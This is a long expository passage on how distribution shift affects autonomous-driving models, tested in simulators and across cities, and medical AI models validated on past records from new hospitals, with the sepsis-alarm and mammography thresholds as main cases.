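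Distribution shift can suddenly change how many cases a model sends for human review. Suppose a hospital sets an uncertainty threshold that sends 10 of its 200 daily scans (5%) to a radiologist. If a new scanner raises the share above the threshold to 30%, the radiologist receives 60. Even if the model's uncertainty is well founded, the hospital needs enough staff to read those scans or a rule for when to switch the model off.

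## Driving experiments in simulation and across cities

The driving benchmarks in the last two sections, such as the Shifts motion-prediction task, compare a model's output with a recording. They can show that predictions get worse in a new city, but not what would happen to a car that acted on them. To find out without endangering anyone, researchers let a model drive a simulated car.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

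An *open-loop* test gives the model input from one moment of a recorded drive and compares the model's plan for the next few seconds with what the human driver did. The next input comes from the recording, regardless of the model's plan. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator moves the car according to the model's output and computes the next input from the car's new position.

Open-loop studies usually report the average distance between the planned and recorded positions (the trajectory error) and the share of plans that would hit a recorded road user. Trajectory error penalises any departure from the human driver's choice, even a safe one, such as waiting behind a cyclist whom the human overtook. A more serious limitation is that open-loop tests, like silent trials, never put the car in the situations its own mistakes would have led to.

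Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much such mistakes can add up when a model learns by imitating an expert. Let ε be the average probability that the model's decision differs from the expert's, measured in situations that arise when the expert drives, and let each decision cost between 0 and 1. Then over T decisions,

expected cost of the model ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε.

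One factor of T appears because a longer drive gives the car more chances to make a first mistake. The other appears because that mistake can take the car into situations that were not in its training data, where every remaining decision may be wrong.

Suppose a model makes ten decisions per second and gets one in 1,000 wrong. A ten-second open-loop test will contain an average of 0.1 wrong decisions. If the model is driving and never recovers from its first mistake, the average is 4.9, which is within the bound of 10. Over 20 seconds, the open-loop figure doubles to 0.2, but the closed-loop figure almost quadruples to 18.8. A model that always recovers within five decisions would make about 0.5 wrong decisions in ten seconds and 1 in twenty. The number of wrong decisions therefore depends heavily on the model's ability to recover, which an open-loop test can't measure.

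### Fail2Drive

Researchers often test driving models in CARLA, an open-source simulator, on the same kinds of scenario that the models trained on, so a high score may reflect memorisation. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of routes, averaging 219 metres, to distinguish memorisation from generalisation. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road layout and traffic, but one contains a single change from one of 17 new scenario classes. For example, an animal rather than a pedestrian crosses the road, or a parked car stands at an odd angle. The table gives the success rates of seven learned models and one rule-based planner on these routes, averaged over three runs.

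| Model | What it receives | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
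| PlanT 2.0 | The simulator's ground truth | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based planner | The simulator's ground truth | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The seven learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, and their mean success rate fell from 63% to 48%. PlanT 2.0 was the best learned model on familiar routes but came second to TransFuser++ on changed ones, so success on familiar routes did not reliably predict which model would perform best on changed ones.

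The type of change mattered more than the choice of model. Gerstenecker and colleagues combined the success rate with a driving score that deducts points for infractions. For the four strongest learned models, this combined score fell by 54% on average where the car needed a behaviour it had rarely or never seen in training, such as waiting at a blocked road. It fell by 34% where the car had to steer around something unfamiliar, by 7% where it had to slow down for something unfamiliar, and by about 4% where the right response was to ignore the change.

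In some scenarios, trucks, vans or hay bales fully blocked the road, and the car had to stop for 60 seconds until the simulator removed them. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its combined score, even though it received the exact position of every object. TransFuser++ lost 26.7%. In one example, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its path but planned to continue at full speed. When a wall blocked the road, the scores of all four models fell from about 100 to 0. Most of the walls carried a picture of a road, which could mislead a camera. But TransFuser++ also has lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and would detect a flat surface regardless of the picture.

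Smaller changes to roadworks had similar effects. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the cones and left only the large warning sign. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the main sign. These models had apparently learned to change lanes in response to particular objects rather than to any obstruction in the lane.

A lower score doesn't always mean more dangerous driving. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios when textures such as snow or stickers covered the signs. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as an infraction.

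Where the changes are largest, the paired scenarios can also differ in difficulty. A fully blocked route, for example, is paired with an open road, which is easier even for a driver who has practised both. Part of the 54% fall may therefore come from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. Replacing a pedestrian with an animal separates the two better, because the correct response stays the same. The 100 pairs are also divided among 17 classes, which leaves only about six pairs per class, so the results for any one class are rough.

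### What the rule-based planner shows

The rule-based planner's success rate fell by 1.8% and its driving score by 1.7%, so the learned models' failures can't be explained by the changed routes being impossible to drive. PlanT 2.0, like the planner, had ground-truth information but still did much worse, so knowing accurately where objects are isn't enough to drive these routes well.

Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the rule-based planner to cover the new scenarios, so its results are not evidence that rules handle unforeseen situations better than learned models do. A fairer comparison would use the planner without that extension, or train PlanT 2.0 on the new scenarios as well.

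Results from another benchmark, InterPlan, suggest that rules can fail just as badly. InterPlan modifies recorded scenes to include construction sites, accidents and jaywalkers. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that had not been extended to handle such scenes, scores 92 out of 100 on common driving scenes and 42 on InterPlan. The paper's own learned policy scores 94 and 71, but it was trained on simulated cones, crashed cars and jaywalkers, so much of InterPlan resembled its training. Developers who cite a rare-event score in a safety case should therefore also state whether the system was trained or programmed for those events.

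### Camera-based planners in an unfamiliar city

Studies of transfer between cities often use Boston and Singapore, because the public dataset nuScenes contains drives from both. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a camera-based planner called SparseDrive only on Boston drives, then ran open-loop tests in Boston and three districts of Singapore. They also tested a method that adjusts the planner during the drive.

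| Test area | Trajectory error | Error after adaptation | Collisions | Collisions after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Before adaptation, trajectory error in Singapore was about twice as high as in Boston. The collision rate was 0.01% in Boston and between 0.10% and 0.51% in Singapore, though the Boston rate is too close to zero for a reliable ratio. One-North and Queenstown had almost the same trajectory error, but One-North had more than four times as many collisions. The two districts would have appeared equally safe under a requirement that limited only trajectory error.

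As with the Lausanne brain scans, part of the increase may arise because the new site is harder. In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) provide a reference point by training the planner further on recorded drives from the new city. This local training reduced a Boston-trained SparseDrive's trajectory error in Singapore from 0.90 m to 0.54 m and its collisions from 0.17% to 0.11%, so at least 40% of the trajectory error came from a lack of local training. The same kind of training helped another planner, VAD, much less, reducing its error only from 1.25 m to 1.19 m.

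Using a random 5% of the Singapore data did little to reduce SparseDrive's error, which was still 0.89 m. When Yasarla and colleagues instead chose the 5% on which their own method was most uncertain, the error fell to 0.83 m. The method compares each scene with a learned set of reference scenes, each linked to a human trajectory, and treats a scene as uncertain if it is unlike any of them. When no local trajectories are available, the method can also generate substitute training targets, which reduced SparseDrive's error to 0.71 m.

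In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of a city's appearance from those of its roads. They generated Boston-style camera images from Singapore scenes, keeping the lanes and vehicles in place. Planners trained partly on these images had a trajectory error of 0.98 m in Boston, compared with 1.17 m when the generated images followed descriptions of Singapore. Appearance therefore seems to account for some of the error. But they found smaller gains in planning than in perception, as one would expect if much of the planning problem lies in the roads and traffic, which the images left unchanged.

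### Adapting during the drive

The method in Fang and colleagues' table is a form of *test-time adaptation*, which adjusts a model's parameters while it is in use, without labels. For each new camera frame, it works as follows:

1. It measures how unsure the model is about its object detections. For a detection with probability q, the measure is the entropy, −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.
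2. It recomputes the plan from the previous frame and measures the distance between where that plan put the car now and where the car actually is.
3. It changes a few parameters to reduce the average entropy plus the square of that distance. In SparseDrive, it can change only 7,680 of about 86 million parameters.
4. It keeps each of these parameters close to its own recent average, and cancels the whole change unless it reduces the distance in step 2.

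Adapting SparseDrive took an average of 18 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre processor. In the Singapore tests, the adaptation removed 10% to 36% of the increase in trajectory error and 8% to 46% of the increase in collisions.

Both signals can mislead the model. Low entropy means the model is confident, but it may still be wrong. The position signal is accurate in an open-loop test because a human drove the recorded car, so each comparison gives the model a brief human demonstration. When the model is driving, the car ends up roughly where the model planned, so the distance between the planned and actual positions is small even if the plan was bad.

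Fang and colleagues ran a small closed-loop test with heavy image noise instead of a new city. The method improved driving scores for all five models. With it, TransFuser++ had collisions on four of ten routes, down from seven, but SparseDriveV2 still had collisions on eight, compared with two on clean images. Where the researchers tried several configurations, they reported the one with the best driving score on these routes, so the results are probably optimistic. Nobody has yet shown in a closed-loop test that the method helps a car in an unfamiliar city.

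Adaptation also complicates a safety case, because the software in use is no longer exactly what the developer tested. Step 4 limits how far the parameters move from their recent average, not from their original values, so small changes could accumulate. In the open-loop tests, Fang and colleagues restored the original parameters after every scene, so those tests don't show what would happen over a full day of driving.

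### Self-play on the map of a new city

In *self-play*, copies of one policy (the model that chooses each action) control many road users in a simulator, and the policy learns from rewards and penalties instead of human demonstrations. This addresses the problem Ross and Bagnell identified, because the policy makes its own mistakes during training and has to learn to recover from them.

Wang and colleagues, whose Boston-trained model reached its goal in only 42% of simulated Singapore scenes (see the first section), then adapted the model through self-play. They used Singapore's lane map, speed limits and approximate traffic density, but no recordings of local drivers. The policy received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. They also penalised it for abandoning actions that were likely under the Boston model, so that it would continue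 to drive like a human.

After this training, success rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on how heavily the developer weights success relative to human-like driving. A model that imitated 3,200 recorded Singapore scenes reached only 55%, though imitation usually improves with more data. Most of the gain came from staying on the road. Failures involving leaving the road fell from 36% of scenes to 0.9%, and failures involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

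Wang and colleagues also tried self-play in Boston alone. The resulting policies did better in Singapore than the original model, but much worse than policies trained through self-play on the Singapore map. The researchers concluded that what a policy learns through self-play is largely specific to the city.

Wu and colleagues found almost the opposite with policies trained entirely by self-play, without human demonstrations, and tested in places absent from their training. A policy trained only on maps of American cities, where traffic keeps right, scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. A policy whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The score measures how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic in features such as speed, spacing and position on the road.

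Realism is an indirect measure of competence. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the imitation models from Boston and Singapore had realism scores of 0.68 and 0.70 but success rates of 42% and 55%, so a small difference in realism can accompany a large one in success. Wu and colleagues' safety score is stronger evidence. It is the lowest of four sub-scores, one of which covers driving in the correct direction. Five policies, four of them trained only on right-hand traffic, averaged 0.83 out of 1 in Singapore, which was among their best results. They couldn't have scored this high if they had often driven on the wrong side. However, each result is based on only about 100 scenes, and in the safety test the other vehicles followed their recorded paths without reacting to the car.

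### Why the results differ

| Study | What the model receives | How it learned | Test | Result in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Camera images | Imitation in Boston | Open-loop | Trajectory error of 1.06–1.32 m, against 0.61 m in Boston |
| Wang and colleagues, before adaptation | Map and true positions | Imitation in Boston | Closed-loop | 42% success |
| Wang and colleagues, after adaptation | Map and true positions | Imitation in Boston, then self-play on the Singapore map | Closed-loop | 87–94% success |
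| Wu and colleagues | Map and true positions | Self-play on maps of American cities | Closed-loop | Realism of 0.747, against 0.748 with Singapore in training |

A model that receives a map and true positions doesn't have to recognise unfamiliar buildings or road markings, which removes part of the shift. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' imitation model also received both and still failed in most Singapore scenes. Those failures, and PlanT 2.0's in CARLA, suggest that imitation from limited data is a separate problem.

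The two self-play studies are harder to reconcile. One likely reason for their different results is the reward. Wu and colleagues reward a car for following its lane and penalise it for driving against the lane's direction, which their maps specify. A policy trained this way can learn to follow the lane, which is correct in both Boston and Singapore. Wang and colleagues' reward has no term for lane direction, so their policy has to learn which side to use from the human data and the other cars. They show the result in a simulated Boston scene, where an imitation model trained in Singapore keeps left and collides head-on with another car.

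Variety in training may also matter. Wu and colleagues varied the size and handling of vehicles, the density of traffic and the weights in the reward. Their policies transferred well even when trained only on maps of Las Vegas or only on maps of five artificial towns, so the number of cities doesn't seem decisive. Wang and colleagues trained their Boston policy on recorded starting positions and goals, with a penalty that kept it close to Boston driving. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

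### From simulators to real roads

The self-play results show that a planner can handle a new city when it receives correct information about its surroundings. A real car must get this information from its sensors, which are also subject to distribution shift. Suppose a planner succeeds in 94% of Singapore scenes with perfect inputs, but the car's sensors provide adequate inputs in only 90%. If the planner fails whenever its inputs are inadequate, overall success could be as low as 84%.

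Maps can also be wrong, for example at roadworks. Wu and colleagues rely on detailed maps of lanes and intersections. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in their maps leave situations such as kerbside parking under-represented in training.

Simulated cars and drivers are also simpler than real ones. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, the policy moves the car directly by small changes in position and heading, and the simulator doesn't model how tyres grip a wet road. In their main tests, the same policy controls every moving vehicle, so the cars may follow the same convention about who goes first at a junction even if human drivers in Singapore would follow a different one. Wang and colleagues say their results don't establish that a policy is ready for deployment, and Wu and colleagues have not yet tested theirs on a physical vehicle.

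Poor results in a simulator also need careful interpretation. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. The claim that it is necessary seems too strong for a system trained on real images, which might fail in CARLA only because the graphics look artificial. The models they tested had also learned from a narrow set of simulated scenarios, so the 22.8% fall is a poor estimate of how much the performance of commercial software would drop. Real robotaxis have had trouble at construction zones too, but this doesn't show that the cause is the same.

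The individual failures are more useful than the average. A developer can block a road on a closed track with hay bales or a parked truck and check whether the real car stops. If the simulator and the track results agree across many such scenes, the developer has some reason to rely on the simulator for scenes too dangerous to stage.

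## Tests of medical systems on past records from new hospitals

Stored data are a fairer test of a program that reads X-rays than of one that drives a car, and hospitals also record what later happened to each patient. In external validation on past records, researchers can therefore run a finished model on thousands of old cases from a hospital that supplied none of its training data and count the errors without putting anyone at risk.

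### How the test works

The researchers fix the model and its decision threshold, then collect the records of every eligible patient over some period, so that the disease is as common in the test as in practice. The model scores each case, and the researchers compare the scores with the diagnoses that followed. They call the result *external* performance, as opposed to *internal* performance on held-out patients from the training hospitals.

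In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries and colleagues (2023) tested a breast-screening program called Mia on Scottish mammograms (breast X-rays). Mia's maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, ran the program without seeing which women had cancer, because people who know the answers can bias a test without meaning to. University researchers then calculated the results in a secure system that the company couldn't access.

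The precision of the result depends mostly on the number of ill patients. The Scottish team calculated that it needed 264 cancers to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points. Readers found cancer in 0.8% of the screens, so finding 264 cancers takes about 33,000 screens.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems to train and test neural networks that find signs of pneumonia. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana University's network. They used the Indiana X-rays only for testing. The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test data.

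| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of the five comparisons that Zech and colleagues made, performance was significantly lower on patients from outside hospitals than on patients from the hospitals used for training. Oddly, the network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data scored higher on the two groups of patients together (0.931) than on either NIH patients (0.733) or Mount Sinai patients (0.805) alone.

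When a test set pools X-rays from different hospitals, a model can correctly rank most pairs of patients from different hospitals without using any information about the lungs. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the other X-rays did. Consider a program that gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low one. It ranks a random case above a random non-case when the case is from Mount Sinai and the non-case is from NIH, which happens 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital and their scores tie. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test set.

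A network can exploit the rule only if it can detect where an X-ray was made. A network trained to do this correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token wouldn't have done much to hide the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

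Researchers call this *shortcut learning* because the model relies on something that is correlated with the disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it. To test whether differences in prevalence encouraged the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital varied. The third column of the table is calculated from the percentages in the first two.

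| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from knowing only the hospital | Network's AUC, both training hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new patients from the same two hospitals, but its performance in Indiana did not improve. It is less certain that the shortcut lowered the network's scores there. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest score, 0.641, and 0.645 to 0.819 for the score of 0.732.

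The model with the largest drop from internal to external performance isn't necessarily the worst one either. In the first table, the score of the network trained on both hospitals fell the most at Indiana but was still the highest there. A hospital choosing between products should compare their external scores rather than the sizes of their drops.

A network trained and tested at one hospital can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different makers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

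The large difference in prevalence has at least two causes. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's were of outpatients. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports also used a looser rule than the other two sites, counting pneumonia as present if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility. The study therefore mixes prevalence shift with concept shift, and Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the causes.

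Some shortcuts work at every hospital, so external validation won't expose them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show one. A network that has learned to detect the tube could score well wherever doctors use tubes. It could then miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

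A sepsis alarm can make the same mistake, because its input includes what doctors have already ordered. Epic's original model is a logistic regression. Several times an hour, it converts a weighted sum of facts from the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. Epic built it from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation, in 2021.

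The researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that Epic's own documents had put it between 0.76 and 0.83. The data end before Covid-19, so the pandemic, which later complicated the hospital's sepsis alerts, can't explain the results.

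Michigan used an alert threshold of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). Sepsis occurred in 843 of them, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. If they had reassessed patients at every high score to find sepsis developing within the next four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

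The model missed the other 1,709 cases, or 67%. Most of these misses did not delay treatment, because doctors gave 60% of the patients antibiotics in time anyway. Of the 843 patients whose cases the model detected, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. An alert could have sped up treatment for those 183, but the model flagged 38 hospitalisations for each one. Doctors were late in treating about 870 patients altogether, and the model flagged about a fifth of them.

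Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The first point is a fair answer to the complaint about false alarms, but at a higher threshold the model would have missed even more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on it.

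### What counts as sepsis, and when

The stronger defence of Epic's figures is that Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Because Epic dated onset to the clinician's response, it had trained its model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do.

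Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how a sepsis model's accuracy changed with the timing of the scores they counted. They used the same 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan throughout. With every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. With only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62. With only scores from before any sign that doctors were testing for or treating sepsis, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. At that stage 5% of the model's alerts were correct, about the same as if patients had been picked at random, since about 5% of all patients developed sepsis.

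The likely explanation is *label leakage*, in which the inputs contain traces of the answer. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspected that some of the data encode the clinician's own suspicion of sepsis. An order for a blood culture, for example, can reveal that suspicion. When Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before that order, the AUC was 0.53. Prediction is also harder for any model at that stage because records contain fewer test results and orders.

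The change from 0.87 to 0.47 is twice the biggest gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Both numbers come from the same model, hospital and patients, so none of the change was distribution shift. A hospital figure that is lower than the developer's is therefore weak evidence of a shift unless both used the same definition of the disease and the same cut-off time.

A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found that the original model also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common (Malcom, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). One possible reason is that the signs of sepsis are harder to distinguish in people who are already very ill.

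### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if organs begin to fail around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers usually infer that clinicians suspected an infection if the patient's record shows both a laboratory culture and antibiotics.

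Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the original and revised models on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The original had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and the revision had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. When they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used to check for sepsis), the revised model still had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.90, which suggests that much of the original's leakage problem is gone.

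| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that are correct | Sepsis cases excluded as too early to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%, possibly far fewer. A hospital needs its own labelled records to find the right threshold. The true detection rate is also below 60% because of the exclusions in the last column. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of cases at Michigan, so the model caught 60% of the remaining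 70%, or about 42% of all sepsis cases.

All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients before using it. The study is therefore not an external validation in the strict sense, and Wong and colleagues say they can't judge how the model would perform without the adjustment. The study is the relevant test for a hospital that plans to retrain the model, but not for one that wants to use it as delivered.

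Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the unadjusted version on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. The usual method gives each patient a single score, which is the highest in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC by this method was 0.86. But a nurse sees alerts one at a time and doesn't know which patients will develop sepsis, so Tuttle and colleagues also checked, for each hour of a stay, whether a high recent score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. By this method the average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

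Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual scores, looking 12 hours ahead, and got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85. Local training may account for some of the difference. Some probably also arises because Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour of the stay. Most sepsis in their data began within 12 hours of arrival, so distinguishing new arrivals from long-stay patients raises a model's AUC when all hours are pooled. Comparing patients only at the same hour of their stay removes that advantage.

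The revised model's measured performance still depends on which definition of sepsis is used. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. The table compares their results with those of the other two studies in which only the rules of the test changed.

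| Model and hospitals | Rule | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original, Michigan | All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| | Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| | Scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |
| Revised, Mass General Brigham | Definition based on Medicare's quality reporting | 0.94 |
| | Sepsis-3 | 0.89 |
| | Surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 0.85 |
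| Revised, Boston area, not locally trained | One score per patient | 0.86 |
| | Scores hour by hour | 0.62 |

The mix of patients can also inflate the AUC, much as pooling two hospitals did for pneumonia. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Part of the higher AUC comes from distinguishing patients well enough to go home from those who aren't, which emergency staff already do.

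Dutta and colleagues conclude that the revised model did not get significantly worse when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. This holds when the cutoff is the order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but under the Sepsis-3 definition the AUC fell to 0.75 when the cutoff was the first lactate test. A requirement for a sepsis alarm should therefore specify the definition of sepsis, the patients and the last moment at which a score counts, because otherwise a vendor could truthfully report almost any figure in the table.

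### Mia and the preset threshold

Breast cancer is a clearer outcome than sepsis because a biopsy can confirm it. In Britain, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and a third settles disagreements. If they suspect cancer, they recall the woman for more tests. The AI system Mia scores each set of mammograms between 0 and 1, and its maker had set the recall threshold at 0.1117. The product carried a CE mark, which indicates compliance with European Union rules.

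De Vries and colleagues ran Mia on 55,916 screens from three years of routine screening in the Grampian region. They excluded only 3.9% of screens, for reasons the maker had specified. Mia's AUC was 0.95. At the preset threshold it caught 97.3% of the cancers the screening service had found, but it would have recalled 47.7% of the women (26,671), compared with the 5.0% the service actually recalled. Only one in 61 of the women Mia would have recalled had a cancer that the service had found.

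The two results are compatible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two healthy women score 0.06 and 0.09 and a woman with cancer scores 0.40. At a threshold of 0.1117, the program recalls only the woman with cancer. If a different X-ray machine doubles the scores to 0.12, 0.18 and 0.80, their order and the AUC stay the same, but the program recalls all three women. Something like this may have happened in Grampian, where clinics used Hologic's Selenia Dimensions machines. Mia's maker had calibrated the program for several other machines, including an older Hologic model, but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

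AUC alone would not have revealed the problem. Zech and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test set to keep sensitivity at 95%, which simulates a hospital that already knows the right threshold. Their calibration results suggest that a fixed threshold might have performed badly. The slope of the line relating predicted to observed risk should be 1, but it was 0.047 for the network trained on Mount Sinai data and tested on NIH patients, and 10.4 for the network trained on NIH data and tested on Mount Sinai patients.

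### Recalibration and the software update

To find a better threshold, De Vries and colleagues gave the maker a set of 16,204 Grampian screens with known outcomes. The maker chose 0.2938, the threshold at which sensitivity and specificity were closest to equal. When the researchers applied this threshold month by month, the recall rate jumped on four of the five X-ray machines, at a different date on each.

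The image files showed that each jump coincided with an update of that machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% under the old version and from 23.8% to 38.6% under the new one, roughly three times as high. Mia itself hadn't changed. The staggered dates make other explanations unlikely, since a change in the population or in referral habits would have affected all the machines at about the same time.

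The first human reader's performance hardly changed after the update, which included several image enhancements. Sensitivity went from 85.4% to 87.9%, and specificity from 95.1% to 95.6%. A clinic that relied on its radiologists to notice a problem with the images would have had no warning.

The maker then set separate thresholds for the two software versions, 0.2712 and 0.4319. The table compares results on the 45,444 screens not used for recalibration.

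| | Women recalled | Cancers caught, of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 (98.3%) |
| Mia, new thresholds | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 (91.4%) |
| First human reader | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 (86.1%) |

Recalibration spared about 16,000 women a recall but missed 21 more cancers, or roughly one for every 760 recalls avoided. Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of the two errors. The maker's rule didn't consider these and gave equal weight to a point of sensitivity and a point of specificity. In this group, a point of sensitivity represents three women with cancer and a point of specificity represents 451 healthy women, so the rule in effect treated one missed cancer as equivalent to about 150 false alarms.

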